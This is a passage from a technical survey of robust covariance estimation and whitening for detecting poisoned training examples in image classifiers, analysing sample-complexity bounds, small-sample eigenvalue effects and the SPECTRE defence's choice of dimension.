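The models have also been wrong about other problems. One example is finding a simple pattern in a noisy four-way array with p entries along each side (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026, *High-Dimensional Statistics*). Statistical-query algorithms need at least p³ samples, while a practical spectral method that works on the data directly needs about p². The low-degree model uses a polynomial's degree as a stand-in for computing time, but some high-degree polynomials have structure that makes them fast to compute. Researchers have used this to solve problems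 that the model predicts to be hard.

There is an exception when the data take only discrete values along the hidden direction. Algorithms based on lattice reduction then find that direction with about d examples, no matter how many moments match those of a Gaussian. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues point out that a little noise makes these algorithms fail. Network representations vary continuously, so the exception is unlikely to help a defender.

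In all three models, robust covariance estimation with a constant poison fraction requires nearly d² examples. However, Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues knew of no reduction for this problem, meaning a proof that a fast algorithm for it would also solve some other problem widely believed to be hard. Such a reduction exists for learning mixtures of Gaussians, based on cryptographic assumptions.

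Later work relies on these bounds. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) calls its algorithm optimal although it needs d² examples, because using fewer would contradict a statistical-query bound for robust regression. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) cites both the 2017 bound and the ε²d² bound as evidence about what efficient covariance estimation requires.

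### An algorithm that needs about ε²d² examples

Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues also gave an algorithm that nearly matches the low-degree bound. It relies on the fact that a small group of clean examples cannot contribute too much of the variance in any direction. In Gaussian data, for instance, the 5% of examples furthest from the mean along a given direction contribute 28% of the variance in that direction.

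The algorithm searches for a dataset that differs from the observed one in at most εn examples and in which no group of 2εn examples contributes more than a fraction α of the variance in any direction. The original data, before poisoning, are one solution. Any other solution differs from the original data in at most 2εn examples, and these contribute at most about α to either covariance. The two covariances therefore agree to within a constant times α, even if some poisoned examples remain in the solution.

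Checking every group in every direction would take exponential time, so the algorithm computes a certificate, a number that bounds the contribution of all groups at once. Older certificates use the fact that a group's contribution in a direction is at most √ε times the square root of the average fourth power in that direction. The best bound this method gives on that average is of order 1 + d²/n, so the certificate is useful only when n is well above εd².

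The new certificate multiplies inner products around a cycle of p examples, ⟨x₁, x₂⟩⟨x₂, x₃⟩…⟨x_p, x₁⟩, and adds up these products over the group. The sum is an upper bound on the p-th power of the group's largest contribution. Estimating this sum directly gives too loose a bound, partly because one unusually long example inflates every product it appears in. Bounding such shared effects separately lowers the number of samples required to about ε²d².

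In full, the theorem asks for about

ε²d^(2 + 10/p)/α⁴ + d^(1 + 5/p)/α²

examples, ignoring logarithms and some smaller terms, and the running time is n^O(p). Three details limit its use for small classes:

- The accuracy α must be at least a constant times √ε. At that limit the first term is d² again, so the saving exists only for a defender who accepts a larger error.
- The theorem also requires α to be below 0.1, which restricts ε to less than 1% even if the constant is 1.
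- The extra powers of d are not small in practice. In 4,096 dimensions, p has to be 120 before the factor d^(10/p) falls to 2.

The algorithm is also far too slow to run. Maleki and colleagues note that the memory for a sum-of-squares program grows as the number of variables raised to the power of the degree, and quote an estimate that 100 variables at degree 6 would take about a petabyte. This algorithm has at least one variable per example in the class.

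### A faster filter for small poison fractions

Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi (2025), in *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator*, give a much faster algorithm that needs only about d examples, provided that ε is well below 1/√d. It assumes data with mean zero and works as follows:

1. Split the class into two halves and compute the covariance of each.
2. Remove any example whose squared Mahalanobis distance under either covariance exceeds a constant times d. Recompute the covariances and repeat until no such example is left.
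3. Within each half, whiten with the covariance of the other half and look for pairs of examples whose inner product exceeds a threshold. Add both members of each pair to a list of suspects.
4. Compute how much the suspects contribute to the variance in each direction. If the contribution is small in all of them, stop and return the covariance of the remaining examples.
5. Otherwise, find the direction in which the suspects contribute most, and score each suspect by its squared coordinate along it. Remove suspects at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, and go back to step 2.

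The filter works because clean examples in high dimension are nearly perpendicular. After whitening, two of them typically have an inner product of about √d in absolute value, which is 64 in 4,096 dimensions. Poison that changes the variance along some direction by a constant amount must lie about 1/√ε standard deviations out, so that direction alone contributes about 1/ε to the inner product of two poisoned examples. An attacker can use the other coordinates to mask this, but Duchi and colleagues prove that enough poisoned examples will still have a large inner product with at least one other. Each round then removes more poisoned examples than clean ones on average, and the expected number of rounds is at most 2εn.

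Once ε reaches 1/√d, the poisoned pairs no longer stand out, and lowering the threshold to catch them also catches clean pairs. The analysis bounds the clean suspects at about ε + ε²d of the class, up to logarithmic factors. In 4,096 dimensions that is 11% at ε = 0.5% and 64% at ε = 1.24%. At ε = 5% the bound exceeds the whole class, so it gives no limit. The suspects' variance then comes largely from clean data, and step 5 can remove the wrong examples. The researchers describe the failure above 1/√d as catastrophic.

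The limit on ε is also consistent with the lower bound, because ε²d² equals d when ε is 1/√d. For smaller ε, robust estimation takes about as many examples as estimation from clean data.

### What this means in 4,096 dimensions

SPECTRE's representations have d = 4,096 dimensions, so 1/√d is 1.6%, or 78 poisoned examples in a class of 5,000. The table applies the formulas to different amounts of poison, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both certificates also require at least d = 4,096 examples.

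| Poisoned images added to 5,000 clean ones | ε | Older certificate (εd²) | Newer certificate (ε²d²) | Inner product of two poisoned examples (1/ε; clean pairs: 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5% | 83,000 | 420 | 201 |
| 63 | 1.24% | 209,000 | 2,600 | 80 |
| 125 | 2.4% | 409,000 | 10,000 | 41 |
| 263 | 5% | 839,000 | 42,000 | 20 |
| 500 | 9.1% | 1.5 million | 139,000 | 11 |

A class of 5,000 examples is large enough only in the first two rows. Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on attacks with 125 or more images, so the newer methods would cover those attacks only if the dimension were reduced.

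Even the first two rows are optimistic. With 2,500 examples in each half, the largest inner product among about 6 million clean pairs would be around 330, not 64, so poisoned pairs would stand out clearly only if ε were below about 0.3%, or 15 examples. Duchi and colleagues prove an error bound of order (ε√d + √(d/n)) log n. At ε = 1.24% and n = 5,000, this is 1.7 before multiplying by log n, but the bound is useful only if it is below 1.

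A more basic problem, which SPECTRE's filter shares, is that the covariance of 2,500 examples has no inverse in 4,096 dimensions. The algorithm treats an example outside the span of the other half as infinitely far away, so step 2 would discard almost every example.

These figures also assume tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. If the clean data have only bounded fourth moments, the filter's guarantee requires ε below about d^(−3/4), which is 0.2% in 4,096 dimensions, or ten examples in 5,000.

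Smaller networks come closer to having enough examples per class. For CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, d is 512 and 1/√d is 4.4%, or 22 examples in a class of 500. At ε = 5%, ε²d² is about 660. Both d and ε²d² are close to the class size, but the const

 factors still matter. Even without poison, the ordinary covariance would need about 10,000 examples for a relative spectral error of 1/2.

### Testing a covariance instead of estimating it

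A defender who already has a covariance matrix from another source might only want to check it. If the matrix is correct, whitening with it gives the clean data identity covariance, and testing a hypothesis often takes fewer examples than estimating a whole matrix. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *The Sample Complexity of Robust Covariance Testing*, showed that poison removes this advantage when the defender measures error in Frobenius norm. Without contamination, about d/γ² examples are enough to distinguish the identity from a covariance that differs from it by at least γ. With a small constant fraction of outliers and γ = 1/2, any test needs on the order of d² examples, regardless of its running time.

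The proof mixes two Gaussians. Nine tenths of the data have covariance I + A, where A is a random symmetric matrix with small entries, and the remaining tenth has covariance I − 9A. The average covariance is exactly the identity. Since A has about d²/2 free entries, there are far more ways to hide the difference between the two Gaussians than there are directions.

This result is less of an obstacle for whitening. A random matrix A with a Frobenius norm of 1/2 has a spectral norm of about 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, the covariance I + A therefore differs from the identity by less than 2% in every direction, which hardly affects the measured separation. The errors that matter for whitening are concentrated in a few directions, and about d examples are enough to test for them, although again only by brute force.

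### Effective rank and the low-variance directions

Some statistical bounds replace d with the effective rank, which is the sum of all the variances divided by the largest one. In the running example the sum is 1,109 and the largest variance is 100, so the effective rank is about 11, even though there are 2,000 dimensions. If the defender could use 11 in place of d, 500 examples would be plenty.

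*Robust subgaussian estimation with VC-dimension* (Depersin, 2020) compares the two kinds of bound for estimating a mean. A bound that uses the effective rank gives an error of about the square root of the sum of the variances divided by n, which is 1.5 in the running example. A bound that uses d and the largest variance gives 20. Even the smaller error, 1.5, is more than the distance of 1 between the clean and poisoned means in case B.

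Covariance estimates have the same problem, but worse. For clean Gaussian data, the absolute error of the ordinary covariance in its worst direction is about the largest variance times √(r/n), where r is the effective rank. Here the error is about 15, which is modest compared with a variance of 100, but most directions have a variance of 0.01. The bound would allow an estimate of 15 for the direction of the shift in case B, and whitening would then reduce the separation from 10 to less than 0.3. The actual error in that direction may be much smaller, but the bound does not guarantee it. Using this bound to guarantee an error of at most half the true variance in the weakest directions would take more than 4 billion examples.

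Whitening depends on the relative error, which is the absolute error after rescaling the data so that every direction has variance 1. The rescaled data have an effective rank of d, so the advantage of a low effective rank disappears.

### Avoiding the covariance

A defender might also skip the covariance and estimate only the clean mean, with the error measured in Mahalanobis distance. The mean has d entries instead of d²/2, and about d examples are enough in principle. But Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues found evidence in both the statistical-query and low-degree models that efficient algorithms need about ε²d² examples for this as well.

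Adil and colleagues studied a similar question for robust linear regression, where the goal is to predict a number from a vector when some of the data are corrupted. Their algorithm does not whiten the data and needs about d/ε⁴ examples, but its prediction error grows as √(εκ), where κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. The guarantee holds only if εκ is below some constant. When εκ is large, a low-degree bound suggests that efficient algorithms need at least the smaller of dε²κ² and ε²d² examples to do much better than always predicting zero.

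In the running example, κ is 10,000 and εκ is 500, so the guarantee does not apply. Adil and colleagues show that an efficient method can still estimate the mean from about d examples when εκ is large, but its error is also of order √(εκ), which is about 22 standard deviations here. That is more than twice the separation in case B. The algorithms that avoid whitening work well only when the variances are similar in all directions, when the defender has little need to whiten.

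## What goes wrong when a covariance is inverted with too few samples

Even without an attacker, a covariance estimated from too few examples can make whitening useless. If a class has no more examples than dimensions, whitening with its own covariance puts every example at the same distance from the mean. With slightly more examples than dimensions, the distances differ only a little, and filters designed for large samples start removing clean examples.

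### Every example at the same distance

The covariance of 500 examples in 2,000 dimensions has no inverse, because the centred examples span only 499 dimensions. The usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the covariance within those 499 dimensions and ignores the rest. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, proved that all Mahalanobis distances are then equal. The result holds for any n points in at least n − 1 dimensions, as long as they are in general position, which excludes redundancies such as duplicates. A short proof goes as follows:

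1. Let the rows of the n × d matrix X be the centred examples. Their covariance is S = XᵀX/(n − 1).
2. The inner products between the whitened examples form the n × n matrix D = XS⁺Xᵀ = (n − 1) X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. The diagonal entries of D are the squared distances from the mean.
3. The matrix X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ projects onto the space spanned by the columns of X. Centring makes each column sum to zero, and X has rank n − 1, so this space contains every vector of length n whose entries sum to zero.
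4. Projecting onto that space means subtracting a vector's average from each of its entries. Therefore D = (n − 1)(I − J/n), where J is the matrix of ones.

Regardless of the data, every diagonal entry of D is (n − 1)²/n, and the squared distance between any two examples is 2(n − 1).

In the running example, whitening puts all 500 examples at a squared distance of 498 from the mean and 998 from each other, even if a poisoned example is moved a million times further out. The whitened examples are the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. Swapping two corners only reflects the simplex, so any score that does not depend on its orientation has the same value for every example. This is true of total distance and of more elaborate scores based on pairs of examples or fourth powers, so none of them can separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

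Searching for a direction that reveals the poison does not help either. Pires and Branco also showed that when d is at least n − 1, for any two-dimensional arrangement of n points, the data have a projection that matches it, apart from stretching, skewing and shifting. In one dimension, any group of examples has a direction along which the whole group falls on one point and all the other examples fall on another. Such a direction exists for each of the roughly 10⁴² ways to choose 25 of the 500 examples, so finding one is not evidence of poison.

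Pires and Branco ran five existing outlier detectors on simulated Gaussian data with 40 examples in 2,000 dimensions. Each detector should have flagged about one of the 40 examples. Two detectors that search for projections with outliers flagged medians of 12 and 17. When the researchers kept only five dimensions, both medians fell to 2. Two other detectors, which reduce the dimension before looking for outliers, each flagged a median of 2 with all 2,000 dimensions.

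### Slightly more examples than dimensions

Once n exceeds d + 1, the distances can differ, but not by much while n is still close to d. An example's squared distance is at most (n − 1)²/n, and the average is always (n − 1)d/n, so the largest possible value is (n − 1)/d times the average, or roughly n/d. For 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the average is 4,095 and the largest possible value is 4,998, only 1.22 times as large.

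The limit exists because each example contributes to the covariance that measures it. Suppose for simplicity that the mean is zero. Let A be the sum of the matrices xxᵀ over all the other examples, and let q = xᵀA⁻¹x. Adding the example itself changes A to A + xxᵀ, and its squared distance becomes

nq / (1 + q).

As an example moves outwards, its squared distance approaches n but never reaches it. A typical clean example in 4,096 dimensions has q ≈ 4.5 and a squared distance of about 4,096. An outlier with ten times that q has a squared distance of about 4,892, only 19% more. This happens even with a single outlier, and a group of poisoned examples adds the masking described earlier.

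Leaving an example out of the estimate removes the limit but inflates the example's distance. A clean example left out has an average squared distance of about d/(1 − d/n), or 22,700, which is 5.5 times the average for examples included in the estimate. If a filter removes a clean example by mistake and re-estimates the covariance, that example then looks like an extreme outlier, so checking the removed examples would not reveal the mistake.

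### What inverting the smallest eigenvalues does

The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along its principal directions. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance should all be close to 1. But Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, point out that when d is a fixed proportion y of n, they spread over the range from

(1 − √y)² to (1 + √y)²,

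however large n is. This is the Marchenko–Pastur range. For 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, y is 0.82 and the range is 0.009 to 3.6.

Whitening with this estimate stretches the direction with the smallest eigenvalue by a factor of 10.5 and shrinks the direction with the largest by a factor of 1.9, although both have a true variance of 1. After whitening, the examples used to compute the estimate have variance exactly 1 in every direction, so the error is not visible in them. The variance of new clean examples would range from 0.28 to 111 depending on the direction, with an average of 5.5.

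The same range applies when the true variances are unequal, because the errors are measured relative to the true values. The relative spectral error here is about 2.6, and the earlier bounds on the measured separation require an error below 1, so they do not apply here.

The spread of the eigenvalues narrows slowly as n grows. Bai and Saranadasa calculate that the largest eigenvalue is 3,039 times the smallest when d/n is 0.93. This ratio is about 400 for SPECTRE's representations. It is still 3.7 with ten examples per dimension, and 1.5 with 100.

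### Filters that remove clean examples

Small samples also affect filters that estimate only the mean and are given the covariance. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) tested several of these on data with about as many dimensions as examples. An eigenvector filter works like the mean filter described earlier and stops once the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is low enough. A quantum-entropy filter uses the same stopping rule, but scores examples by a sum over all directions, weighted heavily toward those with high variance.

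The original code stops when the largest eigenvalue falls below

1 + 3ε log(1/ε),

where ε is the poison fraction that the user expects. At ε = 10% this is 1.69. The threshold works when n is far larger than d, because clean data with true variance 1 then have a largest eigenvalue close to 1. With 500 examples in 500 dimensions, that eigenvalue is about 4 even when nothing is wrong. The filter therefore removes clean examples, which makes the problem worse. Once half are gone, the largest eigenvalue of the rest is about 5.8. The process continues until very few examples remain.

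Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)².

The term √(d/n) accounts for the spread of the eigenvalues, and t controls the false alarm rate. If d/n is at most 16, n is at least 16 and t is at least 5, clean Gaussian data exceed this threshold with probability at most 3e^(−t²/8). The researchers used t = 10, which gives a threshold of 5.99 when n = d = 500.

The table shows the distance between the estimated and true means in 500 dimensions, averaged over five runs with 10% corruption. The third method reweights the examples by solving a series of convex optimisation problems. The last row is the error expected from averaging only the clean examples.

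| Method | Threshold | Error, 500 examples | Error, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | none | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Eigenvector filter | original | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Eigenvector filter | corrected | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum-entropy filter | original | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum-entropy filter | corrected | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Convex optimisation | original | 1.62 | 5.62 |
| Convex optimisation | corrected | 1.17 | 1.67 |
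| Clean examples only | none | 1.05 | 1.67 |

With the original threshold, both filters do far worse than the plain average of all the data. The quantum-entropy filter's error of 20.8 is close to the 22.4 expected from using a single clean example as the mean. With the corrected threshold, both filters do about as well as if they had removed exactly the poisoned examples.

However, these experiments assume that the covariance is known, and Anderson and Phillips left robust covariance estimation from few examples to later work. The poison was also easy to find. The sample mean's error is about what a poison cluster 22 standard deviations from the clean mean would produce, and that is more than twice the separation in case B.

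When the covariance was unknown, they only rescaled the data so that the total variance was right. This isn't enough when the variances differ widely. In the running example, rescaling would leave the ten strongest directions with a variance of about 180, while the corrected threshold is 11.9, so the eigenvector filter would start by removing clean examples along those directions.

Anderson and Phillips tested the filters on real representations of the word "field", computed by four language models in 384 to 768 dimensions. They started with 400 sentences that use the word for farmland, then replaced some of the representations with ones of "field" meaning an area of study. The corrected eigenvector filter failed badly with all four models, and it did worse than the plain average even on unmixed data. The quantum-entropy filter nearly matched the mean of the clean data, but it needed an additional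 rule that stopped it once it had removed more than twice the expected share of outliers.

### The loss of power in Hotelling's test

Bai and Saranadasa calculated how much an estimated covariance weakens Hotelling's test, a standard method for checking whether two groups have the same mean. The test measures the Mahalanobis distance between the two sample means, using a covariance estimated from both groups. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference. If ε is the share of examples in the smaller group and s is the separation, the power is approximately

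Φ(−z + √(n(1 − y)/(2y)) · ε(1 − ε)s²),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, y = d/n, and z depends on the accepted rate of false alarms (1.64 for 5%). The formula is for small separations and requires d to be less than n.

If the covariance were known, the factor 1 − y would disappear. Estimating it therefore multiplies the signal by √(1 − d/n), which is 0.43 for 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions. Suppose 5% of those examples have a mean one standard deviation away from the rest. The test would detect the difference 84% of the time with a known covariance, but only 30% of the time with an estimated one.

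A defender has a harder task because Hotelling's test starts from a correct division into two groups, which the defender doesn't have. But the same factor appears when the defender scores examples one at a time by their total distance. With the exact covariance, a separation of 10 adds 100 to an example's squared distance, which is 1.1 times the standard deviation among clean examples. With the sample covariance, the same separation adds only about 18, or 0.47 standard deviations.

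Bai and Saranadasa proposed a test that avoids the inverse by using the ordinary distance between the two means. It's more powerful than Hotelling's test when d is close to n, if the covariance is reasonably regular. The running example does not meet that condition. Even if the defender knew which 25 examples to compare with the rest, the shift in case B would raise the test's statistic by only 0.05 standard deviations. A test based on Mahalanobis distance with the exact covariance would give about 38. Avoiding the inverse removes the estimation error, but it also discards the information needed to detect the poison in case B.

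### How strong the poison has to be

Defences that look for a direction of unusually high variance have a sharp detection threshold. Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009), in *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise*, studied this threshold for applications such as radar and sonar. They assumed two independent datasets, one that may contain a signal and one with only noise. They whitened the first with the sample covariance of the second and looked for unusually large eigenvalues.

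Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, derived the threshold in a simpler form and showed that it does not require Gaussian data. Let c be d divided by the number of examples in the dataset being searched, and let y be d divided by the number of noise-only examples. A signal produces an eigenvalue outside the range of the noise only if its variance after exact whitening exceeds

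(1 + √(c + y − cy)) / (1 − y).

Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue converges to the same limit as for pure noise. If the covariance is known, y is 0 and the threshold is 1 + √c.

In an example from Nadakuditi and Silverstein with 320 dimensions, 160 examples to search and 960 noise-only examples, the variance has to exceed 3.44 for a signal to be detectable, compared with 2.41 if the covariance were known. They also simulated a test with the same number of dimensions and noise-only examples, varying the signal strength and the number of examples to search. For signals below the threshold, the detection rate was close to the false-alarm rate.

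In a poisoned class, the variance along the shift after exact whitening is 1 + ε(1 − ε)s², so the threshold determines the smallest separation that this approach can detect. The next table gives that separation for ε = 5% in 4,096 dimensions. It assumes that the defender has a separate clean set as large as the class, which is a more favourable setting than SPECTRE's.

| Examples in each set | Examples per dimension | Range of sample eigenvalues | Smallest detectable separation, known covariance | Smallest detectable separation, estimated covariance |
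|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.22 | 0.009 to 3.6 | 4.4 | 14.5 |
| 8,192 | 2 | 0.09 to 2.9 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| 40,960 | 10 | 0.47 to 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 81,920 | 20 | 0.60 to 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

With 5,000 examples in each set, estimating the covariance more than triples the separation required to detect the poison. After whitening, noise alone produces variances of up to 120, and the poison must produce a larger variance to be distinguishable. The formula also requires more clean examples than dimensions. Nadakuditi and Silverstein described the case with fewer clean examples than dimensions as an important open problem.

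The threshold applies even when the covariance is known exactly, because the class itself is a small sample. In the running example, c = 4, so the variance along the shift must exceed 3. In case A it is 1.76, so the principal components of 500 examples do not reveal the shift, even though it is still the direction with the greatest true variance after exact whitening. The variance of 5.75 in case B is enough, and the largest sample eigenvalue should be about 10.6, compared with about 9 for noise alone.

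Even then, the filter needs a suitable threshold. The original rule sets it at 1.45 for ε = 5%, so it would remove clean examples. Anderson and Phillips's corrected threshold is 11.9, above the eigenvalue of 10.6, so their filter would stop without removing anything. Nadakuditi and Silverstein describe a more precise test for a known covariance, based on the distribution of the largest eigenvalue in pure noise. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, its threshold is about 9.1, low enough to detect the poison in case B.

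Whitening with an imperfect covariance estimate can still be better than not whitening. In *Matrix Denoising with Partial Noise Statistics*, Gavish, Leeb and Romanov (2022) studied how to recover a signal from noise with an unknown covariance, given additional samples of pure noise. They found that whitening with the sample covariance adds noise, but that with enough pure-noise samples, a method that corrects for this outperforms methods that don't whiten. The advantage was especially large in high dimensions with very unequal variances.

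## Reducing the dimension before whitening

A defender with too few examples to estimate a full covariance can first discard most of the dimensions and then whiten the rest. SPECTRE does this, which makes robust whitening workable on real classes. But the poison may lie in the discarded directions, and the known guarantees hold only for far fewer dimensions than SPECTRE keeps.

Hayase and colleagues process a class in five steps:

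1. Subtract the class mean from every representation.
2. Find the k directions along which the class, poison included, varies most, and keep only each example's k coordinates along them.
3. Estimate the mean and covariance of these coordinates with the robust filter.
4. Whiten all the examples with the estimates.
5. Score the examples and remove the highest-scoring ones, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned examples.

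With the dimension reduced from 4,096 to 100, a class of 5,000 examples has 50 per dimension. For clean Gaussian data, the relative spectral error of the ordinary covariance estimate then falls from about 2.6 to 0.3.

### How much separation the kept directions preserve

Let δ be the shift between the clean and poisoned means, u₁, u₂, … the principal directions of the clean data, and λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … the clean variances along them. The clean covariance is diagonal in these coordinates, so exact whitening just divides the j-th coordinate by √λ_j. The squared separation is therefore a sum with one term per direction:

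s² = (u₁·δ)²/λ₁ + (u₂·δ)²/λ₂ + … + (u_d·δ)²/λ_d.

Keeping the top k directions keeps the first k terms. The squared separation that remains is

s_k² = Σ_(j ≤ k) (u_j·δ)²/λ_j.

Dividing by λ_j gives a given piece of the shift more weight in directions where the clean data vary little, and the reduction discards those directions. Suppose that the shift in the running example has length 1 and is spread evenly over all 2,000 directions. The top 100 directions contain 98% of the clean variance but only 0.05% of the squared separation. The share of variance explained, which is commonly used to choose k, therefore does not measure how much of the poison remains visible.

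*On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture* (Chang, 1983) derives how the distance between two Gaussian groups in a mixture depends on which principal components one keeps. The components with the largest variances do not necessarily separate the groups best. In one of Chang's generated datasets, most of the separation was in the components with the largest and the smallest variances.

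SPECTRE computes its directions from the whole class, so the poison affects them. This helps the defender somewhat, because the poison adds ε(1 − ε)(u·δ)² to the variance along a direction u and may lift that direction into the top k. Let u_j be the principal directions of the mixture, v_j the variances along them, and M = Σ_(j ≤ k) (u_j·δ)²/v_j. If both groups have the same spread, the squared separation kept is M/(1 − ε(1 − ε)M).

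### Why cases A and B need different values of k

With k = 100, the running example keeps the ten directions with variance 100 and the 90 with variance 1. Case A keeps its separation of 4 because its shift lies along a direction with variance 1. Case B loses almost all of its separation of 10 because the direction of its shift ranks 101st.

Keeping one more direction would solve the problem if the defender knew the true covariance of the mixture. With 500 examples, the 101st sample direction only partly matches the true one. A standard result from random matrix theory describes how well they match when one direction has ℓ times the variance of many others that are all equal. If c is the number of such directions per example, the squared cosine of the angle between the true and the sample direction is about

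(1 − c/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + c/(ℓ − 1)),

provided that ℓ exceeds 1 + √c. Below that threshold, the sample direction is essentially unrelated to the true one.

In case B, ℓ is 5.75. The 100 stronger directions use up about 100 of the sample's 500 degrees of freedom, so c is roughly 1,900/400 = 4.75. The squared cosine is then 0.39, and the separation falls from 10 to about 6.3. A cut halfway between the two means would still put only a few examples on the wrong side. But if the original separation were below about 6.8, the 101st sample direction would capture almost none of the shift.

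It is hard to tell from the sample variances that k should be 101. They would be about 0.36 for the 100th direction, 0.09 for the 101st and 0.08 for the 102nd. A defender who looks for the point where the variances drop sharply would keep only 100 directions and discard the 101st, which is needed to detect the poison.

Case A benefits from a much smaller k. If the defender estimates the covariance from a separate clean set of 500 examples, the Wang and Yao threshold from the previous section implies that with k = 100, poison is detectable only if it raises the whitened variance in some direction above 2.0. Case A reaches 1.76. With k = 11, the 11th sample direction preserves a separation of only about 3, which gives a variance of 1.42, but this exceeds the lower threshold of 1.24. Case B reaches 2.9 with k = 101, which is also above the threshold. These comparisons are approximate because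 the formula assumes that the defender chose the subspace without looking at the class.

### What SPECTRE's tests found

The same conflict appears in real representations. Hayase and colleagues found that k had to be at most 55 in a GAN-based attack with 500 images, and the defence could fail completely at k = 60. In a two-pixel attack with 31 images, k had to be at least 85.

The table shows the share of poisoned images that SPECTRE removed with two fixed values of k, with the best value for each attack, which a defender cannot know, and with an automatically chosen value.

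| Choice of k | Average over attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Best k for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |
| Automatic choice | 98.2% | 87.1% |

A small k fails on weak attacks because a few poisoned images add little variance. For the same shift, 31 images in a class of 5,000 add about a thirteenth of the variance that 500 do, so the direction of the shift ranks lower and a small k can leave it out. The two-pixel example is less worrying than it looks because the trigger worked on only 0.2% of test images even without a defence.

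Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures at large k to the clean data, which can have heavy tails in the lower-ranked directions and distort the robust estimate when examples are few. Chance may contribute even without heavy tails, because in k dimensions a single clean difference can add about k²/n to the variance of one of the filter's quadratic polynomials, which should be 1. For a class of 5,000, this addition is 0.08 at k = 20, 0.6 at k = 55 and 2 at k = 100.

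By this measure, the filter should become unreliable when k is around √n, which is 71 for a class of 5,000 and 22 for a class of 500. This limit is approximate, since the two-pixel attack needed a k above it. But in the running example, k = 101 would let one clean difference add 20 to the variance of a polynomial. In case B, the sample directions preserve enough separation to find the poison, but SPECTRE's filter has too few examples to use that separation.

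The worst-case figures in the table also depend on which attacks they include. They must leave out some of the smallest, because the full results contain several attacks with 15 or 31 poisoned images from which SPECTRE removed none. Those triggers worked less than 6% of the time, so they did little harm. SPECTRE's failures on other classes are more serious. Most of the pixel experiments tried to make the network classify trucks as deer. When the researchers tested nine other pairs of classes, each with 125 images poisoned by a three-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed at most one poisoned image for three of the pairs. For two of those three, the trigger worked more than half the time before any defence. The researchers suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined, in which case no choice of k would help.

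### How the automatic choice works

The automatic choice relies on SPECTRE's outlier score, the quantum-entropy score. After whitening, let Σ̃ be the covariance of the whole class and v_max its largest eigenvalue. An example h has the score

hᵀQh / tr Q, where Q = exp(4(Σ̃ − I)/(v_max − 1)).

The score is a weighted average of the squared coordinates of h along the principal directions. A direction with variance 1 has weight 1, and the direction with the largest variance has weight e⁴, about 55. Replacing the 4 with 0 would turn the score into total squared length divided by k, and replacing it with a very large number would leave only the top direction. Each extreme can fail. In a one-pixel attack with 500 images, scoring by the top direction alone missed 118, total length missed 3, and the intermediate score missed none. In a three-pixel attack with 62 images, the top direction missed 5,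 total length missed 22, and the intermediate score missed 5.

To choose k, Hayase and colleagues do the following for each value up to a maximum:

1. Run SPECTRE with that k and set aside the examples it would remove.
2. Compute the ordinary covariance of the remaining examples in the k kept dimensions.
3. Whiten all the examples with it, including those set aside.
4. Compute the average quantum-entropy score of the whole class.

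They then use the k with the highest average. If SPECTRE set aside the right examples, the covariance in step 2 is nearly clean, and the poisoned examples lie far out after whitening. Otherwise, the remaining poison inflates the covariance, which partly hides the poisoned examples.

The average score is the weighted average of the variances along the principal directions. If the poison raises one variance to v and the others are 1, it equals

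1 + (v − 1) × e⁴/(e⁴ + k − 1).

The last factor is 0.74 at k = 20 and 0.36 at k = 100, so the rule favours a small k unless the extra directions reveal more of the poison. The rule works in the running example if removal is perfect and there is no sampling error. In case A the average would be 1.35 at k = 11 and 1.27 at k = 100, and in case B it would rise from about 1 at k = 100 to 1.66 at k = 101.

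The method assumes that the defender has a reasonable estimate of ε, which determines how many examples to set aside. It also assumes that the shift is visible within the maximum k, which is 100 in the published plots. Finally, it assumes that poison is the main reason for a high score, although an unusual group of clean images could also score high.

Examples left out of a covariance estimate look more distant than they are, whether or not they are poisoned, and the effect is larger in small classes. With k = 100, it raises the squared distance of a clean example by about 2% in a class of 5,000 but by about 28% in a class of 500. The inflation grows with k, so it biases the choice of k towards values that are too large.

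Hayase and colleagues also use the score to find which class the attacker targeted. They choose k separately for each class and pick the class with the highest average score. This identified the targeted class in every attack they tested whose trigger worked more than 33% of the time.

### Which guarantees survive

If the k directions were fixed in advance, the filter's covariance theorem would apply with k in place of d. It would then allow k up to about ε√n, which is 3 or 4 for a class of 5,000 at ε = 5%. For the GAN attack, with 500 poisoned images and k = 55, the theorem would require about 370,000 examples. For the two-pixel attack, with 31 poisoned images and k = 85, it would require about 190 million.

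The 2022 theorem of Wang and colleagues on SPECTRE-type filtering requires even more examples, about d²/ε³, and a separation of at least a constant times √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ is the bound on the poison's relative variance. At ε = 5%, the square root is between 1.7 and 2.0, depending on ξ.

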